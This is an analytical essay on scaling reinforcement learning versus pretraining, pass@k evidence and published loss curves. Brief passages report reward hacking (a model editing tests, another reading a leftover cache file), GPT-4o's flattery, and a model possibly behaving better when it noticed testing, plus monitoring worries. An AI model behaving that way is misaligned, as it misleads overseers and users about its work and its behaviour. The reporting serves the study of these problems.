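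The settings in *DeepSeek-R1* also suggest that the early gains took little compute. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 512 rollouts each, or 5.3 million rollouts. Even if every rollout had run to the maximum length, the total would have been 0.21 trillion tokens, about a tenth of the 2 trillion that Erdil assumed. The training therefore used at most about 2 percent as many FLOP as pretraining. R1 itself used nearly the same settings in its first stage of reinforcement learning. So the early gains took even less compute than You believed, which left more room to grow.

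Developers used up that room quickly. In July 2025, xAI showed a chart that Ord takes as evidence that its model Grok 4 used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. In November 2025, he thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached this point but were probably close.

According to secondhand accounts, Cursor has used more compute to train its models further than went into pretraining the base models. Digital Applied, a marketing agency, reports this for the post-training of Composer 1.5. Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* reports that about 85 percent of the total compute for Composer 2.5 went into Cursor's own further training. That includes additional pretraining as well as reinforcement learning, so the share of reinforcement learning alone is lower. Cursor is an unusual case because it built Composer 2.5 on a free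 base model from another company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not seem to have published comparable shares for their 2026 models.

You's prediction about convergence has therefore held up for at least one large developer. The slowdown he thought possible had not appeared by mid-2026. Scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose 12 points in the 10 months from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, compared with 24 points in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5. But developers kept adding chips during this time, so these gains are weak evidence about what would happen without new ones.

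### Ord's comparison with longer answers

Ord compares scaling up reinforcement learning with letting the model write more before it answers, which uses more test-time compute. He draws on two charts OpenAI published when it announced o1 in 2024, which plot the model's AIME score against training compute and test-time compute. A 100-fold increase in test-time compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while a 100-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. Because the score rose about half as steeply with reinforcement learning compute, Ord concludes that this compute has to grow 10,000-fold to match a 100-fold increase in test-time compute.

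Ord checks this rule against later models. During the training of o1 and o3, a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning raised the AIME score from about 26 to 88 percent. With ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, o3 reached the same scores using about a third as many tokens, as the rule predicts. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3, but Ord had to assume that its reinforcement learning had also grown tenfold, so this comparison adds little evidence.

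Each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much pretraining compute as its predecessor. Ord also estimates that a comparable gain from reinforcement learning would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. He thinks developers could still afford one or two more tenfold increases beyond GPT-5, after which further gains would no longer be cheap.

The evidence for the 10,000 figure is thin. Taken literally, the o1 chart's scores imply a factor of about 4,000 and the o3 chart's about 7,000. All the data come from one company, and the training curves come from one kind of test. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also argues that OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was such a small part of the cost. Methods have improved since then. In tests by Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL's curve was more than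 twice as steep as GRPO's.

Doubling the steepness halves the number of tenfold increases needed, so Ord's factor of 10,000 would become 100, and reinforcement learning would be as good as test-time compute. But ScaleRL's advantage was measured in much smaller runs, and its curve flattens out at a pass rate of 0.61 on the problems it was tested on, while OpenAI's showed no clear ceiling over a 10,000-fold range. Shen and colleagues also found that the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning was larger for models with more pretraining. Probably no single exchange rate holds for every model and method.

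Even at Ord's rate, more reinforcement learning can be a good use of fixed hardware, because the training is done once per model, while longer answers take extra compute every time. Suppose a developer uses 50 percent of its compute for serving and 5 percent for final training runs, as OpenAI's figures for 2024 and 2025 roughly suggest, and splits the 5 percent evenly between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Ten times as much reinforcement learning would take 25 percent of its compute instead of 2.5. If the model then needed a third as many tokens for answers of the same quality, serving would fall from 50 percent to about 17. The extra training would therefore use 22.5 percent of the developer's compute and free about 33 percent. The developer could not repeat this, because another tenfold increase would take two and a half times all the compute it has.

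### Problems, environments and rewards

Reinforcement learning can run out of suitable problems as well as chips. It needs problems that the model solves sometimes but not always, so a better model needs harder ones. Cursor found that its coding model, Composer, came to solve most of its training problems during a run, so the company kept selecting and creating harder ones. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2. To create some of these tasks, an AI agent removes a feature from a working program. The model then has to rebuild the feature, and the program's existing tests check the result.

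Finding suitable problems also takes computation. Patel and AJ describe a training stage in which Alibaba's Qwen team used fewer than 4,000 problems, which had to be varied, new to the model, and as hard as possible while still within its ability. Finding such problems generally means running the model many times on a much larger pool of problems and discarding most of them.

Problems that involve tools or software also need an environment, a simulated setting where the model acts and gets results. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, about a quarter of what Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on training in 2025. Most environments run on ordinary processors, so a shortage of AI chips would not stop developers from building more of them. But slow environments would be a bigger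 problem in a shortage, because AI chips can sit idle while an environment responds. Tasks that last for hours also delay each update to the model.

The checks can be wrong, and training then rewards the wrong behavior, a problem called reward hacking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited the tests instead of fixing the code. In one of Cursor's tasks, Composer 2.5 recovered a deleted function's description from a leftover cache file. Cursor found such cases with AI monitoring tools, which also need compute. More training can make the problem worse. DeepSeek used rewards based on human preferences only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, because longer training on them risked reward hacking.

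Many valuable tasks have no automatic check. For writing, strategy or medical advice, developers can have another model grade each attempt against a written list of criteria. OpenAI had more than 260 physicians write such criteria for its health benchmark. Patel and AJ are optimistic about this approach and expect better reasoning models to be better graders. But they acknowledge that training is less stable where nobody can define a correct answer, and they attribute part of GPT-4o's excessive flattery to OpenAI's training on user preferences.

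Developers could avoid some of this work if practice on checkable tasks also improved performance on the others, which it does only sometimes. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but did not bring a general improvement. The team's forecasts of how scores would grow with compute were also less accurate for coding and planning than for mathematics.

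## Whether reinforcement learning adds ability or draws out what pretraining gave

A developer with no new chips can keep its best base model and put more of its compute into reinforcement learning. If this training only makes the model do reliably what the base model already does occasionally, the base model limits the gains, and the developer eventually has to pretrain a better one. If the training can also teach the model things the base model can't do, capability can keep rising from the same base model for as long as the developer has suitable problems to train on.

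Researchers usually test whether reinforcement learning adds ability or only draws it out by measuring pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Training should raise pass@1 in either case, but the results should differ at large k. If training only draws out existing ability, the base model should catch up as k grows. If training adds ability, the trained model should keep its lead, because extra attempts don't help with a problem the base model can't solve.

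Training can lower pass@k at large k while it raises pass@1. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves one in 5 percent of attempts and the other in 1 percent. Training raises the first rate to 90 percent but lowers the second to zero. Pass@1 rises from 3 to 45 percent, while pass@256 falls from 96 to 50 percent.

### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models on mathematics, code and problems with images. The mathematics models were Llama 3.1 8B and versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each (k = 1), but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and physics questions,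 the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128.

Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model's ability is an upper bound on what current reinforcement learning methods can reach. All six algorithms they tested fell well short of that bound, leaving pass@1 more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Better training methods could therefore improve performance a great deal without adding any new ability.

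Researchers at Nvidia suspected that earlier training runs had been too short and too narrow. They used a method called ProRL to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model for thousands of steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles, and reported that it solved problems its starting model could not. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), written by a team that includes four of ProRL's developers, then compared the two models on 3,404 questions, giving each model between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question. The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, and failed on 175 that the starting model did solve.

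Cheng, Huang and colleagues found a similar mix in the Qwen and Gemma models they trained on mathematics. Usually pass@1 rose and pass@1,024 fell, but on BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the base models rarely solve, both trained models had higher pass@1,024. Three puzzles show how different the outcomes can be:

| Puzzle and trained model | One attempt, before and after training | Many attempts, before and after training |
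|---|---|---|
| Graph coloring, ProRL | 12% → 96% | 100% → 100% (2,048 attempts) |
| Leg counting, ProRL | 4% → 28% | 40% → 30% (1,024 attempts) |
| BoxNet, Qwen3-14B | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34% → 51% (1,024 attempts) |

Cheng, Huang and colleagues show mathematically that the BoxNet result need not reflect new ability, even though it appears to. They assume that training changes only how often the model picks each strategy from a fixed set. If training makes the model pick a rare but valid strategy more often, pass@k rises even at large k.

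They also sorted the Qwen model's solutions to 240 questions by strategy. The trained model used fewer strategies per question than the base model (an average of 2.66, compared with 3.24), but 12.7 percent of its answers used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that those strategies are new, because a strategy that the base model uses 5 percent of the time would be missing from 16 attempts 44 percent of the time.

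The same account could explain why training on mathematics improves performance on some other tasks and worsens it on others. The training would help if the strategies it strengthens also work on the other task, and hurt if they displace strategies that task needs.

It is unclear whether longer training would widen the range of problems a model can solve. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) first narrows this range and later widens it. Wu and colleagues found that it kept narrowing, but their run lasted only 300 steps, a tenth as long as ProRL's. On a set of olympiad problems, their model had gained 13 and lost 22 by step 30, and had gained 5 and lost 61 by step 300.

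ProRL stopped improving after about 3,000 steps. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued the training on 64 H100 chips in two ways. With the original 16 rollouts per problem, the mathematics score rose from 61.7 to 62.0 in 134 hours. With 512 rollouts per problem, it reached 62.9 in 123 hours. The larger groups also nearly doubled generation speed, because the chips spent less time waiting for memory. Liu and colleagues conclude that the plateau came from too little exploration. However, the gain is small and measured in pass@1, so it could still come from ability the model already had.

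### How the choice of test affects the verdict

The result depends heavily on k, the number of attempts allowed. A language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so with enough attempts a base model would eventually solve any problem. Saying that it "can already" solve a problem therefore means that it can within some number of attempts. If that number is 2,048, as in the graph coloring example, using the base model instead of the trained one would take about 2,048 times as much computation and a way to recognize the right answer. A small k can miss existing ability, because a model with a success rate of about 1 percent could still fail 256 times in a row. Success after training then doesn't prove that the ability is new.

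Easy tests favor the base model. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, ProRL's starting model already solved 1,411 of the 1,547 mathematics questions, so training could add at most 136. The trained model solved 9 of those 136 but failed 62 that the starting model had solved.

The difficulty of the training problems also matters. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), updating the model only on problems with no successes in eight rollouts raised pass@256 above the base model's, while updating on easier problems could lower it. Some of the losses seem avoidable. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) tests a method meant to preserve the model's ability to solve problems that the base model solves only occasionally, and attributes most of the method's advantage to keeping those problems solvable. This evidence comes from one model family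 and two mathematics benchmarks.

Guessing is another complication, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and a program that guessed at random would have a 64 percent chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, as judged by an 8-billion-parameter language model. By this measure, a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained with reinforcement learning outscored its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The difference was small on two easier tests, and there was no improvement on Minerva.

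Guessing probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Base models also caught up on coding problems, where a guess almost never passes all the tests.

### Experiments that vary the pretraining

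In the chess experiments described earlier, Shen and colleagues varied both pretraining and reinforcement learning. They tested 36 combinations of the two, using models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters and up to 52 billion pretraining tokens. Comparisons of finished models don't vary the pretraining, so they can't show how much the base model matters.

Pretraining loss strongly predicted the puzzle score after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation, which is 1 in size if the two orderings match perfectly, was 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of reinforcement learning and 0.99 at 10²⁰. So more reinforcement learning didn't remove the differences between base models.

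The amount of pretraining data mattered most to how much a model gained from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. This gain had a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens, which accounts for about 70 percent of the variation. Among models pretrained on the same amount of data, those with more parameters gained slightly more from each increase.

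These results are for pass@1. In the larger chess models, reinforcement learning left pass@16 nearly unchanged or slightly lower, and extra pretraining was often the better way to raise it. Changes in the probabilities of individual moves may explain this. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly reinforced correct moves the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted the correct move from below 5 percent probability into the model's top three, but it also reinforced wrong moves.

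Shen and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter language model, using 14 checkpoints that had seen between 10 and 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. Again, loss predicted the final score, and models pretrained on more data improved faster. But the longest pretraining run took about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 1/5,000 of the compute used for LLaMA 3-70B. Chess is also unusually simple, with a vocabulary of 81 tokens and exactly one accepted solution per puzzle. The experiments are good evidence that the base model matters, but the numbers may not hold for leading models.

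Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, varied the pretraining in an even simpler setting, handwritten digit recognition. They made some digits much more common than others in the pretraining data, then rewarded the network for correct answers. Training on the common digits lowered pass@k. Training on the rare ones raised it at first, but then the network began to forget the common digits and pass@k fell. The more uneven the pretraining data, the longer the network took to learn the rare digits.

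A network that started from random parameters did not lose coverage in this way. This result doesn't show that a language model could skip pretraining, because a random guess at a digit is right a tenth of the time, while random text almost never solves a mathematics problem.

Nguyen and colleagues think the same process explains the conflicting results for language models. In their view, practice on hard problems expands what a model can do, but forgetting hides the gain on subjects the base model already knows well. They also found that reinforcement learning leaves language models so close to their base models that a linear approximation often predicts their outputs well. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) likewise reports that training changed which answers a model gave to arithmetic problems, but not how it represented reasoning errors internally.

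### Does a fixed base model limit the gain?

The argument for a ceiling has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Reinforcement learning improves a model on a task only if some of its rollouts succeed.
2. The successful rollouts come from the base model.
3. A fixed base model therefore limits what reinforcement learning can achieve.

When the reward is all or nothing, a model learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all fail. Partial credit avoids this problem. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on puzzles in a programming language they had invented. At first the model solved none of 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each, and ordinary reinforcement learning did not improve it. Sun and colleagues then rewarded it for the share of test cases each program passed, which produced a few complete solutions. After they switched back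 to the all-or-nothing reward, the success rate stayed below 1 percent for about 450 steps and then climbed to almost 100 percent.

This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning can add ability. The base model's original success rate may not have been zero, but after 12,800 failures it was probably below 0.03 percent, too low for any practical number of attempts to make the model useful. The result depends on tasks where a program can grade partial progress. In the paper's other experiments, the trained models coped with harder versions of familiar problems but did badly on problems that needed a qualitatively different approach.

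The second premise is strictly true only at the start, because after each update the rollouts come from the updated model. This is why a curriculum that starts with easier problems or separate skills can help. Suppose a problem takes three independent steps and the base model gets each one right 5 percent of the time. It will solve the whole problem once in 8,000 attempts on average. If practice on the separate steps raises each rate to 80 percent, the model will solve it about half the time. In a programming task about bouncing objects, Sun and colleagues found that models that had practiced with rotating containers and rotating objects separately improved on problems that combined the two, though less so as the problems became more complex.

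Successful solutions can also come from outside the model. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in three rounds. In each round, they picked 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what the model could solve, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions, and then used ordinary reinforcement learning. This raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points.

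The teacher's solutions contain information that the base model may lack, so this doesn't show that a model can exceed its limits unaided. Finding the right problems also takes a lot of computation. Cai and colleagues made 768 attempts at every problem to measure its difficulty. A developer that is behind can get solutions from a stronger model, but the leading developer would need human experts or a much longer search with its own model.

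The conclusion is therefore too strong if it means that the base model sets a hard ceiling. The base model mostly determines how much compute further gains require. If a model solves a problem once in 8,000 attempts, a developer needs 8,000 rollouts on average to find one success, and 80,000 if the rate is ten times lower. Partial credit and curricula reduce the compute needed where suitable tasks exist. Where they don't, a developer with a fixed stock of chips will eventually gain more by using those chips to pretrain a better base model.

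## Has capability come apart from pretraining? The record of OpenAI and Anthropic

The experiments in the previous section mostly used small models. Outsiders had almost no information about the base models behind the largest commercial ones until late 2026. On 22 November, Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining loss going back to GPT-3.5, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's on 4 December. Comparing these figures with scores on the capabilities index gives a rough idea of how much the companies' models improved without a better base model.

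### The two loss curves

OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news. It then barely changed until GPT-5.2, almost three years after GPT-4, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in Don't Worry About the Vase. The one exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model. Loss started to fall again with GPT-5.3. By November 2026 it was 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased OpenAI model, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese-language report from 机器之心 that gives values from both companies' charts. The drop from 0.91 to 0.732 means that the probability the model typically assigns to the correct next token rose from about 40 percent to about 48 percent.

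Loss fell more evenly across Anthropic's models. It was 0.313 for Claude 1 (March 2023), 0.295 for Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) and 0.279 for three successive Sonnet models between June 2024 and February 2025. It reached 0.250 with Mythos Preview in April 2026. The best released model, Fable 5.2, has a loss of 0.237, and an internal model from November has a loss of 0.225.

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Anthropic's lower numbers therefore do not mean that its models predict text better. If one company averaged over tokens and another over characters, and a token had 3.5 characters on average, a loss of 0.90 per token would be about 0.26 per character. Even after converting the units, the losses would still depend on the data, because some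 code is more repetitive and therefore easier to predict.

The two companies' trends differ most between early 2025 and early 2026. The loss of Anthropic's models fell by 10 percent from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview, while OpenAI was still releasing models whose base was hardly better than GPT-4's.

### Equal loss, different scores

Kaplan's main evidence that loss fails to capture much of a model's capability is that models with nearly the same loss have very different scores. The table includes the public scores and uncertainty ranges from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* as a check on Anthropic's internal index (AECI). "Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is the common name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

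| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Public index (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 (118–131) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 (140–144) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 (144–149) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 (131–139) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130 (fixed by definition) |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 (129–139) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 (138–143) |

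From GPT-4o to o3, AECI rose by 22 points while loss fell by 0.002. GPT-4.5, which like GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower. At that rate, the base model can explain less than one point of o3's gain, though this is a rough estimate. The public scores show the same pattern, and the ranges for GPT-4o and o1 do not overlap. The gain from Claude 3.5 to 3.6 Sonnet is within the uncertainty, but the gain to 3.7 is probably real.

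These comparisons hold loss constant but few other factors. Epoch AI tested o1 and o3 at their high reasoning settings and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with up to 64,000 tokens of thinking, so part of the gain comes from test-time compute, which has to be used again for every answer. OpenAI also had 11 months between GPT-4o and o3 to improve its fine-tuning data and methods, and it used ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1. The base models may differ too, because two models can predict OpenAI's code equally well and still contain different amounts of medical or legal knowledge.

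The comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 shows that a model with a worse base can be the better model, and Kaplan concludes that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. The comparison does not show that GPT-4.5's better base was worthless. To test that, OpenAI would have to give both base models the same reinforcement learning, and the controlled experiments in the previous section suggest that the better base would then produce the better model.

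The examples also come from the period when scaling up reinforcement learning still took little compute. A developer starting today with a heavily trained reasoning model can't expect to gain another 22 points with as little compute.

Anthropic's more recent models look different:

| Claude model in 2026 | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
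| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Across these seven models, lower loss mostly goes with higher scores (correlation −0.95). Seven models are too few to show that lower loss caused the gains, since post-training presumably improved over the same months. The relationship is also not exact, as Fable 5.2 scores 3.6 points higher than the August internal model at almost the same loss. But if capability had stopped tracking improvements in pretraining by early 2025, it is not clear from these results that this continued.

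### The fall in OpenAI's loss since early 2026

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Cotra and Denain report that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. 机器之心 puts the uncertainty range at roughly 4 to 10 times. The fit excludes OpenAI's unreleased model, whose loss of 0.732 puts it about two months of progress ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra at the new rate.

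Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. From 0.732, OpenAI would reach that range in about two and a half to four months at the new rate, or one and a half to two and a half years at the old one. It is much less clear what those models could do. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

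The sevenfold figure depends a lot on the flat period. GPT-4.5 had already reached a loss of 0.876 in February 2025, but OpenAI then went back to base models with higher loss. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-5.5 was only about as good as GPT-4.5 by this measure. The record low fell by 0.114 in the three years from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5 and by 0.115 in the 21 months from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, which is 1.7 times as fast. That smaller acceleration is still impressive, because loss normally gets harder to reduce as it falls.

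There are several possible explanations, and they have different implications for fixed hardware.

Delayed gains are one possible explanation. A company that keeps building products on the same base model can discover better pretraining methods for years without any effect on its published loss. When it finally trains a new base model, all the gains appear at once. This fits both OpenAI's long plateau and the smoother curve at Anthropic, which seems to have updated its base models more steadily. It also implies that progress should slow once the backlog of unused methods runs out, though the unreleased model shows no sign of that yet.

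Larger training runs would produce the same curve. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training FLOP, which would largely settle whether larger runs explain it, but OpenAI's chart plots them only against dates. Of the possible explanations, this one would matter most without new chips, because a developer could repeat such gains only by taking chips from other uses.

Model size seems to have contributed to Anthropic's capability gains. By the company's own fit, Mythos Preview scored almost six points above the earlier AECI trend, while the later Claude Opus 4.7 scored only about one point above it. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, treats Mythos as a new model family, larger than Opus, and suspects that its arrival brought a one-time jump, followed by a moderate acceleration. With that jump included, a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the data well.

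AI systems may also be speeding up the research itself. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes most of Anthropic's current faster pace to AI automation, though Anthropic redacted the reasons. AI assistance is a weaker explanation for the start of OpenAI's fall, because a model released in February 2026 depends on research done in 2025, when AI agents were less useful. It could explain more of the later part.

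Finally, some of the pattern may come from the measurement. Mowshowitz raises the concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for the new tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) that came with GPT-4o. If, for illustration, the new tokenizer produced 5 percent fewer tokens from the same code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.859 on GPT-4's scale, and the apparent plateau between the two models would be an improvement. This could explain part of the flat period, but not the drop in 2026, unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

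Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the whole curve is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. The test text is also all code, so a company could lower its loss by training on more code. Raschka cites the share of code in the training data as an example of the unglamorous work that still improves pretraining.

A mixture of causes seems most likely. The backlog and the return to stronger base models can explain why the fall began suddenly, and AI-assisted research may have helped keep it going. OpenAI could narrow down the explanations considerably by publishing the FLOP for each model.

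### Why the capabilities index did not speed up as much

The index kept rising in 2026, but far less than seven times faster. On Epoch AI's public version, OpenAI's score rose from 128.3 with GPT-4o in May 2024 to 152.0 with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, or 15 points a year. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 around nine months later, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. That is about 19 points a year, only a quarter faster than before.

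Anthropic's models showed no such mismatch. Their loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview and by 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to the November internal model. AECI also rose about twice as fast in the second period. The second loss figure is less reliable because it covers only seven months and compares a released model with an unreleased one.

A change in the source of the gains could be one reason for the mismatch at OpenAI. Until 2025, its scores rose through reinforcement learning and longer answers while loss stayed flat. If further gains of that kind then required more compute, as the arithmetic of reinforcement learning suggests, better base models may have replaced them and kept the index rising at a similar speed. This explanation is consistent with the data, but OpenAI has not published enough about its post-training to test it.

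The two scales also have no fixed conversion rate, so a drop of 0.01 in loss may not correspond to as many points at 0.77 as at 0.90. The full benefit of a new base model may also take time to appear, because developers have to adapt their reinforcement learning to it.

An average over many benchmarks can also hide large gains in one area. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on a version of the index limited to mathematics but 164 on the software engineering version, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. OpenAI's lead is in mathematics, which is odd because its loss is measured on code. Either the loss on code reflects a broader improvement, or post-training strongly influences which subjects benefit.

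### The speed-up of 2024

Growth in the index had already sped up once, while OpenAI's loss was flat. Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast in 2024 and 2025 as in the two years before. Epoch dates the change to April 2024 and links it to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. But OpenAI did not release its first reasoning model, o1-preview, until that September, so either the date is imprecise or something else contributed. On a separate measure, the length of tasks that models can complete began growing 40 percent faster in October 2024.

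Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the connection by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and checking how well each curve predicted the performance of later models. On three of four measures, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

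Progress on the fourth measure, based on the benchmark WeirdML, did not accelerate. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on tasks like that. The three measures that showed acceleration concentrate on mathematics and programming, where programs can check the answers. The acceleration may therefore have been much weaker in other subjects. Epoch AI also cautions that reinforcement learning, longer answers and more inference compute all arrived within a few months, so their separate effects can't be measured from the trend.

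The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) thinks that each company sped up only once. He made this argument in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread, after METR's November 2026 assessment. In his reading, the 2024 acceleration was almost entirely OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models show nothing similar until late 2025. Each company's pace roughly doubled when it sped up, then stayed at the new level. He suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may simply be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later than at OpenAI. Nobody credited AI agents with the 2024 acceleration, because the agents were not yet good enough.

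If he is right, much of the recent progress came from a change in method that a developer can make only once. His argument is a useful check on the idea that AI is speeding up its own research, but the loss data fit it only partly. Reinforcement learning doesn't affect pretraining loss, yet Anthropic's loss fell substantially between early 2025 and April 2026, and faster after that, so something other than reinforcement learning must also have been improving. In February 2025, well before the late-2025 break, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also gained 7.6 points over its predecessor at the same loss. But Anthropic's best model improved by only about two points on the public index over the next six months, so the large-scale version of the method may have come later.

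### Pretraining quality and the size of the run

The claim that AI progress depends less on pretraining than it used to can mean two things. One is that models improve without a better base model, as OpenAI's did from GPT-4o to o3. The other is that more efficient methods produce a better base model without a larger training run, in which case progress still depends on the quality of pretraining but no longer on the size of the run.

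On fixed hardware, the only direct obstacle to progress is capability's dependence on the size of training runs. The best evidence that this dependence has weakened comes from Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, who disclosed that most of the company's 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many of them far less. According to 机器之心, some of the models below that level advanced the frontier. Kaplan explains that capability has grown mainly through algorithmic progress, so training compute is now a much weaker guide to a model than its loss. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, even with no limit on the pace of its research.

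McCandlish's statement covers most models, not all, so the largest may have exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. California and New York use that figure as a threshold to decide which developers their AI safety laws cover. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 that the threshold should be ten times lower, and the disclosure supports its case.

Kaplan adds, however, that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it. If a developer's training runs stay at 10²⁶ FLOP while its methods become 3.5 times more efficient each year, the rate that Whitfill and colleagues estimated, then after two years each run achieves what would have taken about 12 times as much compute at the start. But if finding those methods takes ten times as many experiments as before, the developer still needs more chips. Anthropic's compute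 bill for the third quarter of 2026 was larger than its bill for the whole first half of the year. Its record shows that the best models do not need ever larger training runs, but not that a company with a constant number of chips could have found the same methods.

### If developers could not improve pretraining

If companies adopted the common limits on loss that Pachocki proposes, Kaplan expects that they would apply far more reinforcement learning to smaller, cheaper base models. They might even move ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where the limit would not count it. Another problem, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, is that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

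Kaplan thinks this shift could make models more dangerous. Anthropic put four models through post-training at about the same time and scored them for misaligned behavior in automated audits, where lower is better. Haiku 5.5, with the smallest base model, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67. Kaplan calls the result preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most likely to notice that it was being tested and may have behaved better because of it. He adds that Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and that intensive training magnifies the effect of any badly designed reward. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that models with better pretraining can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

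Fixed hardware would encourage the same shift less strongly than a cap on loss, which frees the chips a developer would have used to train better base models. With a fixed stock of chips, the developer could still improve its pretraining methods, and it would have to choose between pretraining and reinforcement learning according to which gave the larger gain.

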